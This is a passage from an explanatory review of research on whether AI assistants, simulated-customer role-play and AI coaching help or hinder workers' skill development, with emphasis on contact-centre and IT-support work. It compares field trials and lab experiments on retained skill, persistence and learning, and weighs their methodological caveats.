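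The agents' English also improved. The researchers had a language model rate the agents' messages for clarity and for how closely they resembled a native speaker's American English. Scores were already high, but they rose after the agents got the assistant, especially for agents in the Philippines. Customers became more polite and asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often.

These results are based on the text agents sent, some of which the assistant wrote. Two agents who paste the same suggestion will look alike whether or not either has learned anything. The topics customers raise also affect the wording, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their evidence on shared methods only suggestive. Messages agents wrote during assistant outages would be more informative, since every word would be their own.

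The spread of good methods may also depend on top agents continuing to invent them. The developer trained the model on these agents' chats, and if they increasingly send its suggestions instead of writing their own replies, the developer will have fewer new examples for training later versions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in the assistant's usefulness during their study, but warn that it could decline later. They suggest that companies might pay the best agents for the examples they contribute.

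### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested a similar assistant with support agents who had less than a year in the job. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 such agents the assistant for four weeks in January and February 2024. The agents handled refunds, exchanges and delivery problems in chats of about eight minutes, often several at a time. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which agents could send, edit or ignore.

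Access to the assistant reduced the time to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Average ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. Ni and colleagues think this is because company rules determine what an agent may offer, and the assistant could not change them.

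These are effects of being offered the assistant. Agents used it in about 29% of their chats on an average day, and 18% of them never used it. Going from never using it to using it in every chat raises an agent's ratings by an estimated 0.18 points or so.

As in the American study, weaker agents gained the most. Ni and colleagues divided agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the trial. In the lowest fifth, access to the assistant shortened chats by 5.7% and raised ratings by 0.81 points. In the top fifth, chat length did not change significantly, but ratings fell by 0.28 points and the share of customers who returned within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points.

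The top agents identified problems faster with the assistant but were then slower to reply. Ni and colleagues found that those who used it spent more time in other chats while the first customer waited, mostly in the later stages of a conversation. The extra repeat contacts came mainly within ten minutes, which is consistent with customers feeling that the agent had left before finishing. The researchers found little sign that top agents had received harder cases or worse suggestions, or had relied too heavily on the assistant, which they used about half as often as the weakest agents did. Ni and colleagues consider disrupted workflow a likely but unproven explanation.

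The effects on ratings in the top and bottom fifths may be overstated. Some agents were in the bottom fifth partly because of bad luck, and their ratings would have recovered without any help. Comparing them with bottom-fifth agents who had no assistant should remove this recovery from the estimate. But the average rating of bottom-fifth agents with the assistant rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect is 0.81. The estimate therefore probably includes some of the recovery, unless similar agents without the assistant did not recover at all, which would be surprising. Similarly, some agents in the top fifth had been lucky, and their ratings would have fallen anyway. This problem is less likely to affect the finding that replies slowed, since Ni and colleagues did not sort agents by how fast they replied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for the same problem and found that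 output rose among agents of every skill level after the assistant arrived, whereas output among the best agents would have fallen if their earlier luck had simply run out.

Alibaba's experiment did not measure learning. The company never took the assistant away from agents who had been using it, and it gave the tool to everyone the day after the trial ended, so the two groups could not be compared without it afterward. Agents who used the assistant replied 7.7% faster in the final stage of a chat, where it offered no suggestions. But it had helped with the same customer a few minutes earlier, so the faster replies may only mean that a chat that starts well is easier to finish. Ni and colleagues leave the question of whether agents learn or lose skills in the long run to future research.

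### Newer attempts to separate learning from help

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment outside customer support that did remove the AI. Participants worked on a task with or without an AI assistant and then, without any help, answered questions about its content and the root cause of the problem. Less educated participants who had used the AI did modestly better on these questions, and neither education group did worse after using it. The researchers say the gains "carry over" but avoid calling them learning, because the questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same task. Someone can repeat a good answer they have just read without being able to solve the next problem.

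However, other researchers found that people who lost access to an AI after 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026).

A trial now under way may provide more evidence about support staff. Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, describe an experiment in which a large technology company randomly gave some sales and support employees AI tools, including assistants that listen to calls and display suggestions. They plan to examine whether any gains come from workers improving or from less productive workers leaving, a question that also complicates the experience curves. They registered the trial in May 2026 and have not posted results. Random assignment will make the comparison more reliable, but the company has since given the tools to all staff.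 Unless the data include a period without the tools, it may still be hard to tell learning from continued help.

### A job they already had

Agents could learn either more or less from current assistants than from the far weaker one that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. A better model can explain why a solution works, which might teach more than a ready-made sentence. But the older assistant displayed nothing in about a third of chats, so agents kept practising on their own, and they would lose that practice with an assistant that always had an answer.

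Some newer systems also handle routine chats themselves. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Alibaba experiment, in August 2024, in which an AI handled certain standard chats while human agents supervised and took over if something went wrong. These were less than 10% of all chats, and customers rated them lower than when people handled them. The agents gave more attention to their remaining, less standard chats, which might be good practice. But an agent who only supervises does not try out replies and see how customers react, which is how Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learned. Wang and colleagues warn that making supervision a specialized job could erode workers' skills over time.

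The product and the questions in the American study were also fairly stable, so advice drawn from old chats remained correct. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that where products change quickly, an assistant might spread new methods sooner or hinder learning by recommending outdated ones. IT support changes whenever a company replaces its equipment or software, so either could happen there.

Above all, these agents were getting better at a job they already had, with a steady stream of real customers to practise on. Even so, the only gain they were shown to retain was some speed at familiar work. A support agent who hopes to move to the IT desk doesn't get calls about broken routers, so this kind of assistant could help only after an employer had hired the agent for that job.

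## Can practice on simulated customers prepare people for real ones?

A language model can play callers to an IT desk, so the support agent can practice before being hired. Medical and nursing schools have long used actors as practice patients. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training as effective but hard to scale, because one person has to play the patient and another has to supervise. A model can do both jobs at any hour. This helps the agent only if getting better at talking to a model also makes them better with people.

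### A practice call

To build a practice call, designers write a scenario, instructions for how the customer should behave, and a scoring guide. In an invented example, an employee's laptop disconnects from the company network ten minutes before a presentation. The employee changed a password that morning, and the laptop is still using the old one. Under the instructions, the model playing the employee should mention the password only if the agent asks what has changed, get more irritable when the agent wastes time, and calm down once the agent acknowledges the deadline. The scoring guide gives credit for acknowledging the problem, finding out what changed, avoiding jargon and checking that the fix worked.

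The caller opens with "Your network is down again and I'm presenting in ten minutes." The agent asks whether the caller has tried restarting the laptop. "Twice. The last person asked me that too." The agent asks for the IP address, but the caller doesn't know what that is. The agent changes approach and says, "You've only got ten minutes, so let's get you online. Has anything changed on your account today?" The caller remembers the new password, types it in and connects, and the agent says goodbye.

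After the call, an AI coach compares the transcript with the scoring guide. Its feedback might read: "You found the fault by asking what had changed, and you calmed the caller by mentioning the deadline. Try doing both in your first reply. This caller didn't know the term 'IP address', so describe where to look on the screen. Before you hang up, ask the caller to open the presentation." The agent then takes another call with a different hidden cause, so remembering the last answer won't help. The coach comments only on replies the agent has already given, unlike an assistant that suggests replies during a chat.

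Models do not automatically play people convincingly. Louie and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model told to play a patient with symptoms of depression described its feelings in formal, diagnostic language. More careful instructions help. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), people with at least two years' experience in service jobs read 200 complaint conversations with a customer played by AI and gave them an average realism rating of 4.12 out of 5.

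### Practice with and without feedback

Practice with a realistic partner can still teach the wrong lesson. Louie and colleagues built CARE, a program in which trainee counsellors exchange text messages with AI patients, and tested it on 94 novices in the US and UK. In one 75-minute online session, each novice chatted with one AI patient for ten minutes, practised with a second for twenty, and chatted with a third for ten. The researchers randomly chose which novices also got AI feedback during the practice. For each message a novice sent, the feedback gave its strengths, what to improve and a possible alternative.

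The researchers measured how the share of messages that used a skill well changed between the first and last chats. Among novices who practised without feedback, the share showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points. Among those with feedback, it rose by 5.4 points, which could be due to chance. The difference between the groups was 15 points, or 0.72 standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback therefore prevented a decline in empathy, but the trial does not show that it improved empathy.

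Louie and colleagues think the novices were responding to how the AI patients behaved. The patients had instructions to resist suggestions, and novices in both groups made fewer unhelpful suggestions. But the patients reacted the same way to empathetic and cold messages, so novices without feedback had no sign that empathy was worth the effort. The last patient was also less open about feelings, which encouraged fact-finding questions instead. Since everyone met the patients in the same order, part of the 9.6-point fall may reflect a harder final chat rather than harm from practice. A harder final chat would not explain the difference between the groups, because both faced the same patient.

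A simulated caller who stays furious whatever the agent does could similarly teach the agent that acknowledging a deadline is pointless. Designers can avoid this by making the caller's mood depend on the agent's replies. The simulated customers in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* responded to the other side fairly well, scoring 4 or 5 out of 5 on this measure in 88.5% of ratings.

Novices who got feedback also improved at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had told them, but neither gain was clearly larger than the change in the group without feedback. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether CARE teaches more than a textbook chapter or role-play with a classmate.

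People were poor judges of their own progress. Those who got no feedback became more confident in their listening skills while their empathy fell. In that group, 48% said afterwards that they had used suggestions successfully, compared with 14% of those who got feedback. Trainees who have learned little may therefore still tell a company that role-play helped them.

Feedback could also discourage people. One novice, whom the program corrected on six of seven messages, said it felt like "nothing's ever going to be right for this AI". Others noticed that its advice contradicted what it had just recommended. Louie and colleagues suggest grouping mistakes by type and showing one example of each.

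### What an AI coach taught in twenty minutes

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) ran a larger trial with 968 American adults, described in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*. They registered their analysis plan before collecting the data. Participants each had three four-minute text conversations with an AI playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job or whose mother had cancer. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. A control group got no coaching. A second group watched two videos by a human communication expert, totaling 92 seconds. A third got written feedback from an AI coach after each of the first two conversations and could ask it questions. The fourth got both the videos and the AI coach. Each session took about 20 minutes.

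GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, scored every conversation on three behaviours that make people feel heard and three that make them feel unheard. The table shows each group's change compared with the control group, in standard deviations. For the last three behaviours, a negative number is an improvement.

| Behaviour | Videos | AI coach | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the partner to say more | +0.20 | +0.59 | +0.56 |
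| Acknowledging the partner's feelings | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.61 |
| Showing understanding | +0.25 | +0.46 | +0.58 |
| Giving unrequested advice | −0.56 | −0.57 | −0.88 |
| Turning the conversation to oneself | no clear change | −0.22 | no clear change |
| Dismissing the partner's feelings | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.62 |

Kumar and colleagues also report a gain of 0.98 SD from the AI coach on an overall score, which adds up the three good behaviours and subtracts the three bad ones. The coach's largest effect on any single behaviour was 0.59 SD. The overall score runs from −12 to 12, and the researchers count 2.9 points as 1 SD. But before any coaching, participants' scores had an SD of 4.1 points. Measured against that wider spread, the coach's effect would be about 0.7 SD, which is still large for two short rounds of feedback.

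Improvement also varied a lot from person to person. With the AI coach, 21.6% of participants improved by more than measurement error would plausibly explain, compared with 2.9% of the control group. Most people's scores did not change enough for the researchers to be confident that those individuals had improved.

Short videos can teach some of what simulated practice teaches. A minute and a half of video raised the overall score by 0.55 SD and reduced unrequested advice as much as the AI coach did. People can apparently learn a rule like "don't try to fix it" just by hearing it. The coach did better than the videos at getting participants to encourage, acknowledge and understand, perhaps because these depend on finding words that suit what the other person has just said.

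The participants were 46 years old on average, and the researchers found no sign that the coaching worked better or worse for older people. This is encouraging for displaced mid-career workers, although the task was a short conversation, not a new occupation.

The same model, GPT-4o, played the partner, coached the participants and scored them, and both coach and scorer used the same list of behaviours. Participants might therefore have learned what GPT-4o scores highly. CARE has a similar weakness, because its feedback and scoring software were both trained on the same set of expert-annotated counselling transcripts. Intelligent tutoring systems also raised scores much more on tests that matched their lessons than on standardized ones.

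Kumar and colleagues checked the scores by showing 150 other people pairs of conversations and asking which would make someone feel more heard. People chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, which is about chance, but 73% of the time when they differed by five points and 93% when they differed by ten. The model's scores therefore reflect something that people notice. According to the researchers, an observer would prefer the later conversation about two-thirds of the time after a gain as large as the one from the coach. But their statistical model, which smooths the raw percentages, implies about 58%.

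Participants reused one of the coach's recommended phrases in full in only 1.3% of conversations, so they hadn't simply memorized its sentences. They also had no coach while writing, and in that sense the trial measured unassisted performance. But the final test came minutes after the coaching, with another AI partner in the same chat window. Neither this trial nor CARE tested whether anyone did better with a real person, or whether the skill lasted until the following week.

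Both trials also penalize some behaviour that an IT desk needs. Someone with a dead laptop calls to get advice, which a grieving friend may not want. The support agent may already be good at calming people down, but needs to practise doing it while diagnosing an unfamiliar fault. A scoring guide borrowed from counselling would leave out the diagnosis and might lower the agent's score for offering the solution too soon.

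### Evidence from contact centres

No published field trial appears to have trained contact-centre agents with customers played by a language model and then measured how they handled real calls. The closest study is *The Impact of Simulation Training on Call Center Agent Performance* (Murthy, Challagalla and colleagues, 2008), which compared a call simulator with ordinary role-play at two of the largest American companies. Trainees used the phone, computer and software they would have on the job, so they had to listen, talk and type at once, which text-based practice doesn't require.

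According to Multichannel Merchant's *The Benefits of Simulation-Based Call Center Training*, both groups at the first company took the same eight-day course except for 1 to 1.5 hours near the end, when one group used the simulator and the other did role-play. The simulator group's calls were then at least 13% shorter on average. At the second company, the simulator group gave 8% more correct responses, and its advantage grew as calls became more complex.

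These are impressive results for about an hour of training, and the comparison is unusually fair because the other group also practised. It is less clear how far they apply to ordinary work. Murthy and colleagues describe their measures as on-the-job performance, but Multichannel Merchant mentions six call scenarios at the first company and calls the second study experimental, so some of the results may come from prepared test calls. A language model can also improvise in ways the 2008 simulator could not, which may make practice richer but harder to keep accurate.

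Other field studies have tested AI coaching on real conversations, with no simulated customer. *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021) reports randomized experiments at two financial technology companies, run before today's language models existed. The AI coach was software that analysed agents' sales calls and gave them feedback. In the first experiment, 429 agents got either this coach or a human one. Agents in the middle of the performance rankings gained the most from having the AI coach instead of a human, while those at the bottom and top gained little extra. The weakest agents got more feedback than they could absorb, and the strongest disliked taking it from a machine.

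The researchers then gave 100 of the lowest-ranked agents less feedback, and their performance improved substantially. In a third experiment, with 451 low- and high-ranked agents, agents performed best when human managers passed on the AI's feedback (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2020, *Coaching Sales Agents?*).

AI assistants, by contrast, helped the weakest support agents most. An agent can send a suggested reply without understanding it, but has to understand feedback to use it. Someone who has just moved into IT support is likely to start near the bottom of the rankings, so one or two corrections per call may help them more than a full report.

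Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a similar combination of AI and human coaching at a European financial firm's call centre. Trainers met each agent about every two weeks and used to base their advice on three recorded calls. In 2023 the firm began giving trainers an AI analysis of all of an agent's calls, starting at different times for different teams. Agents' average time per call then fell by about a minute, or 9%, compared with agents whose trainers did not yet have the analysis or who no longer took the regular training. The reduction was 17% for newer agents, who spent less time with callers on hold, and 7% for longer-serving ones.

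The agents never used the AI themselves, so these were gains in unassisted performance on real calls, which neither CARE nor Kumar and colleagues measured. But there were only five teams, the firm didn't assign them at random, and many of the comparison agents were much more experienced. Adjusting for time in the job reduced the estimate from 14% to 9%, which suggests how much the choice of comparison matters. This kind of coaching also needs recordings of real calls, which a laid-off agent trying to enter a new occupation doesn't have.

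### Claims about onboarding time

The boldest claims for simulated practice come from companies that sell it. Retorio's *AI Role-Play for Customer Service Training (2026 Guide)* (2026) claims that one telecom company cut onboarding time for customer-care staff by 41%. Elsewhere Retorio says new staff become productive in 38–42% less time, citing its own data on 4,609 sales and service workers at more than 80 client companies. Centrical, another vendor, says new agents become proficient 20–40% faster, a figure that CX Foundation (2026), an industry website, describes as self-reported.

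McKinsey's *Rewriting the playbook* describes a pilot at a technical help desk, where the work is close to the job the support agent wants. New hires practised on customers played by AI, and the share of positive interactions rose by about 33 percentage points over several sessions. This suggests they got better at the simulation, but McKinsey reports no comparison group and no results from real calls.

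Onboarding time is also an awkward measure because the company decides when onboarding ends. If a contact centre replaces a ten-week course with six weeks of AI role-play, it has cut onboarding time by 40%. But McKinsey says that new hires usually take four to six months to reach peak performance, and if these agents still need five months, they have only moved four weeks of their learning from the classroom to real customers. A company that buys role-play software may rewrite an outdated course at the same time, and the rewriting alone could save weeks.

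A fair test would randomly assign new hires to AI role-play or to the same number of hours of role-play with a trainer. The company would define proficiency the same way for both groups, based on real calls rather than simulator scores, and count the days from hiring until each agent reached it. It would have to switch off any AI assistant during the scored calls, because a good assistant could hide any difference between the groups. Accuracy and repeat calls should count as well as speed, and the results should include everyone who started, including those who left.

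A six-month trial would be long enough to see whether an early lead lasted. Large contact centres could run one with their usual new hires.

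## When does help from AI leave people less skilled?

A technician who fixes a laptop also gets a little practice at finding faults. If an AI assistant finds the fault, the laptop still gets fixed, but the technician has only practised typing in the fix. Help from AI can therefore raise people's output while slowing their learning.

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for using an outside aid, such as a notepad, calculator or search engine, to reduce the thinking a task requires. Offloading is often sensible, as when a technician looks up a part number, but it becomes a problem when the AI does the step that the person needs to learn. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, connects this with research on "desirable difficulties". Learning often lasts longer when practice feels harder because learners have to remember things, check their work and correct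 their own mistakes.

AI may also reduce persistence, the willingness to keep working on a problem that takes a while. Someone used to getting answers in seconds may find it hard to spend ten minutes looking for one without help. On a test where people can leave questions blank, low persistence looks much like low skill. But a technician who gives up too early may only need a reason to keep trying, while one who never learned to read a network log needs teaching.

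### Developers learning an unfamiliar tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to learning a new skill at work. The researchers gave 52 software developers two tasks that required Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps programs written in Python do several things at once. All the developers had more than a year's experience with Python, and none had used Trio. A randomly chosen half also got a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone had written instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes, and the researchers told them to work as fast as they could. The developers then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

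The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. This is 0.74 standard deviations, a large effect for a session of about an hour. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. But everyone in that group completed both tasks, while 4 of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second.

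The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked developers to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Developers could also learn more from some errors than from others. For example, one warning appears when code sets up a job but never waits for it to run. It is hard to fix without learning how Trio handles such jobs, which the quiz tested. The researchers had not planned to compare types of question, so this result is less certain than the overall one. If this result holds, it is a concern for IT support, where most of the work is finding faults.

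The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | What they did | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | 4 | Had the AI write all the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | Asked a question or two, then left the coding to the AI | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | 4 | Kept asking the AI to check or fix their code | 31 min | 24% |
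| Generation, then comprehension | 2 | Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as developers who had no AI, while the twelve in the first three rows averaged about 33%. Relying on the AI did not always save time. The people who kept asking it to fix their code were the slowest and also learned the least.

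These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. A developer who already understood similar tools would probably ask better questions and also do better on the quiz. Still, the scores suggest that developers can learn even when the AI writes the code, if they then try to understand it. Slowing down did not seem to help by itself, as people who typed out the AI's code did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it.

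Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that the developers got a flat fee and had no reason to care about the Trio library after that day. A new employee who expected to use it for years might read the code more carefully, but a help desk that counts closed tickets also encourages people to hurry. The researchers expect greater losses from coding agents, which do more of the work themselves and don't require the user to think of questions.

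### Students practising for an exam

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger trial, with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the students practised, then took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor", which used the same GPT-4 model with added safeguards.

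GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, but these are percentages of low averages. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier draft, reports that students without AI scored about 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 in the exam, while those with GPT Base scored about 42 and 27. The exam loss was therefore about 5 points, or 0.2 standard deviations, much less than the developers' loss of 15 to 17 points.

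Teachers supplied GPT Tutor with the correct solution to each problem and notes on common mistakes, and the model was instructed to give hints but never the full answer. Students who used it scored about 65 in practice, 127% higher than classmates who had a textbook and no AI. The two groups' exam scores were almost the same, so the safeguards removed the harm but did not increase learning.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used GPT Base as a "crutch", getting answers without working through the problems. Its wrong answers might also have harmed learning. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. If errors were the main problem, students should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong. But its errors had no clear effect on exam scores, although they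 clearly lowered practice scores. GPT Tutor was both more accurate and less willing to give answers, so comparing the two cannot separate the benefits of these changes.

The students misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought it had helped them do better in the exam. A displaced worker studying alone with a chatbot could make the same mistake for months, with no exam to reveal it.

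### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues measured persistence directly in three online experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. One group could ask GPT-5, which the researchers had supplied with the answers, for help with the first 12 problems. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved. The second experiment repeated this with some changes, and the third used reading comprehension.

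| Experiment | Solved alone: had AI earlier | Solved alone: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying answers, so more people who were weak at fractions remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

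Skipped problems also counted as unsolved. Even if people could have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest came from wrong answers, though people also make more mistakes when they try less hard. Some participants may have been annoyed to lose a useful tool when they had no financial reason to carry on.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might reduce persistence. Instant answers may lead people to expect problems to take less time, so ordinary effort feels excessive. People who rarely work through a difficulty alone may also fail to discover what they can do. The experiments did not test either explanation.

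In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of problems alone, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but it had only three easy problems. People who had access to the AI but chose not to use it solved 89%, far more than people who never had access. Neither group used AI, so those who chose not to use it were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. Similar differences may explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

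In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to change how much people relied on help by varying how many points they lost for using it. They had 124 graduates put six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to a simulated AI, and then alone again. Each solved puzzle earned one point. Each request for help showed the correct position of one object and deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another.

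People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap, averaging 6.7 requests compared with 3.3 when it was expensive. Between the first and last phases, people without AI improved by 1.95 correct placements per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if easy help displaces practice, but the statistical evidence for these differences is weak. All three groups were about equally accurate at the end. They differed most clearly in speed, with the cheap-help group taking 112 seconds per puzzle in the last phase, compared with 92 for people without AI and 87 for those with expensive help.

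The time people spent working before they asked for help predicted their improvement better than the number of requests did. Each extra minute of independent work during the 20 minutes was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. People chose when to ask, so this doesn't prove that waiting helps. But whether it does would be easy to test, and Wu and colleagues suggest that software could encourage a first attempt or delay its help.

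### Experiments in which people kept or gained something

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, to answer an email from an imaginary boss. The reply had to diagnose a problem at a business such as a cafeteria and propose a solution. Participants with an assistant based on GPT-4.1 scored higher than similar people without it, by 1.24 standard deviations among the less educated and 0.83 among the more educated.

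Everyone then answered questions about the case without AI, and most of the AI users' advantage disappeared. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI still scored 0.17 SD higher than those who had not. Among more educated participants, the difference was 0.07 SD, which could be due to chance.

The researchers do not call this learning, because the questions were about the same case. The gain also came entirely from a question about the root cause, which the assistant had often helped to find. Scores on two multiple-choice questions did not improve.

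Participants seem to have remembered more when they put in more effort. Among those who asked the assistant for a lot of help, people who spent more time than usual on the task scored 0.67 SD higher on the later questions than people who spent less. The two groups' emails were about equally good, so a manager who read only those could not have told who understood the case. Time is only a rough measure of effort, and participants chose how much to spend.

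Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, studied something closer to retraining. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The other could use textbooks, videos, other people and anything else except language models. On the final exam, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

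The comparison is useful because the other group had real alternatives, as a displaced worker would. But 20 people in that group dropped out, compared with 9 in the ChatGPT group. The result understates the benefit of ChatGPT if the least motivated students left, since those who remained were stronger than the original group, but overstates it if keen students left because they disliked studying without ChatGPT. Everyone could also bring a one-page cheat sheet to the exam, and ChatGPT may have helped people write a better one. The subject was also unusual, because students using ChatGPT were gaining experience of what they were studying.

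Beginners found it hard to direct their own study. Those who had ChatGPT but no further guidance averaged 38%. Those who also had a list of topics in a recommended order averaged 45%, though the difference could be chance. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. Students with very little prior knowledge did not clearly do better with ChatGPT than with other resources. Anand and Idan think a beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an explanation is incomplete. They also report that people who were good at prompting and checking the AI gained more, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this skill was self-rated or observed.

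*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students learned more when they were allowed to use AI. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of the sessions allowed AI. Students from those sessions scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards. A week later, they were still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead and also wrote somewhat better essays without help.

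Students most often asked the AI to explain concepts. Of the students who used it, only 9% mainly had it do the work for them. These students handed in good essays at the first session, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who never had AI. As in the experiment with developers, students chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons between types of user are weaker evidence than the overall result.

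### Why the results differ

The American study makes the evidence more mixed, because its support agents seemed to keep some of their speed when their AI assistant failed. The table compares the studies.

| Study | Work done with AI | Time with AI | When people worked without it | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Real customer chats | Months | During outages | Little change after one month, faster after three |
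| Shen and Tamkin | Coding with a new library | Up to 35 minutes | Minutes later | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues | Maths practice | Part of four sessions | Same session | Worse with a plain chatbot, unchanged with safeguards |
| Liu and colleagues | Fractions or reading | About 10 minutes | Immediately | Worse |
| Wu and colleagues | Logic puzzles | 20 minutes | After a short break | Equally accurate, slower after cheap help |
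| Cruces and colleagues | A business email | About 10 minutes | Immediately | Slightly better for less educated people |
| Anand and Idan | Self-study | Three days | After the study period | Better |
| Contractor and Reyes | Study and an essay | Up to 35 minutes | Minutes and a week later | Better |

No experiment has varied the task, the length of exposure, the feedback and the test together, so any explanation of these differences is inference. The most plausible explanation is that AI does harm when it does the step that people later have to do alone. The Turkish students had the chatbot solve problems and then had to solve similar ones themselves. The developers' assistant prevented errors, and the developers later did worst at finding them. In the undergraduate experiment, AI could write the essay, but the test covered the topic, and students with AI spent slightly more of their time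 reading and searching. They also kept most of their writing practice, because the share of time they spent writing fell by only about 5 percentage points.

Instructions and rewards probably mattered too. The undergraduates knew that their main task was to learn and that their pay depended on how well they did. Anand and Idan paid a bonus to the students with the best exam scores. The developers were paid a flat fee and had to finish quickly, and participants in the fraction experiments were not paid for accuracy. The Turkish students' practice scores counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to get the right answer however they could.

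The support agents who copied the most suggestions kept the most speed during outages, though by this reasoning they should have learned the least. But they had far longer to learn than people in the short experiments, and their results after only a month are consistent with those experiments. They also still handled some chats without suggestions.

The agents may also have had an advantage because they got feedback from real customers, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues think taught them. In the fraction experiments, people saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, but this taught nothing new to anyone who had copied a correct answer from the AI. Developers could test their code by running it, but code from the AI usually worked the first time.

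The tests also differed in that the outage test measured only speed, while the developers' quiz tested whether they understood a new tool. The support agents might have done badly on a quiz about why their solutions worked, and the developers who had used AI might have done well on a timed test that was a near copy of the first task.

On an IT desk, faults recur and callers react, and both features seem to have helped the support agents. But a queue of tickets rewards speed, and finding faults is the skill that suffered most among the developers. Someone new to the field may also have less to build on. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers worked better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not.

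Most of these results come from tests taken within minutes, when people may still remember an answer or be irritated at losing the AI, and both effects may fade. Fan describes one longer experiment, by Barcaui, in which 120 people studied with or without an unrestricted chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. This is some evidence that the losses last, but it comes from a single small experiment, and the undergraduates who gained from AI have been followed for only a week.

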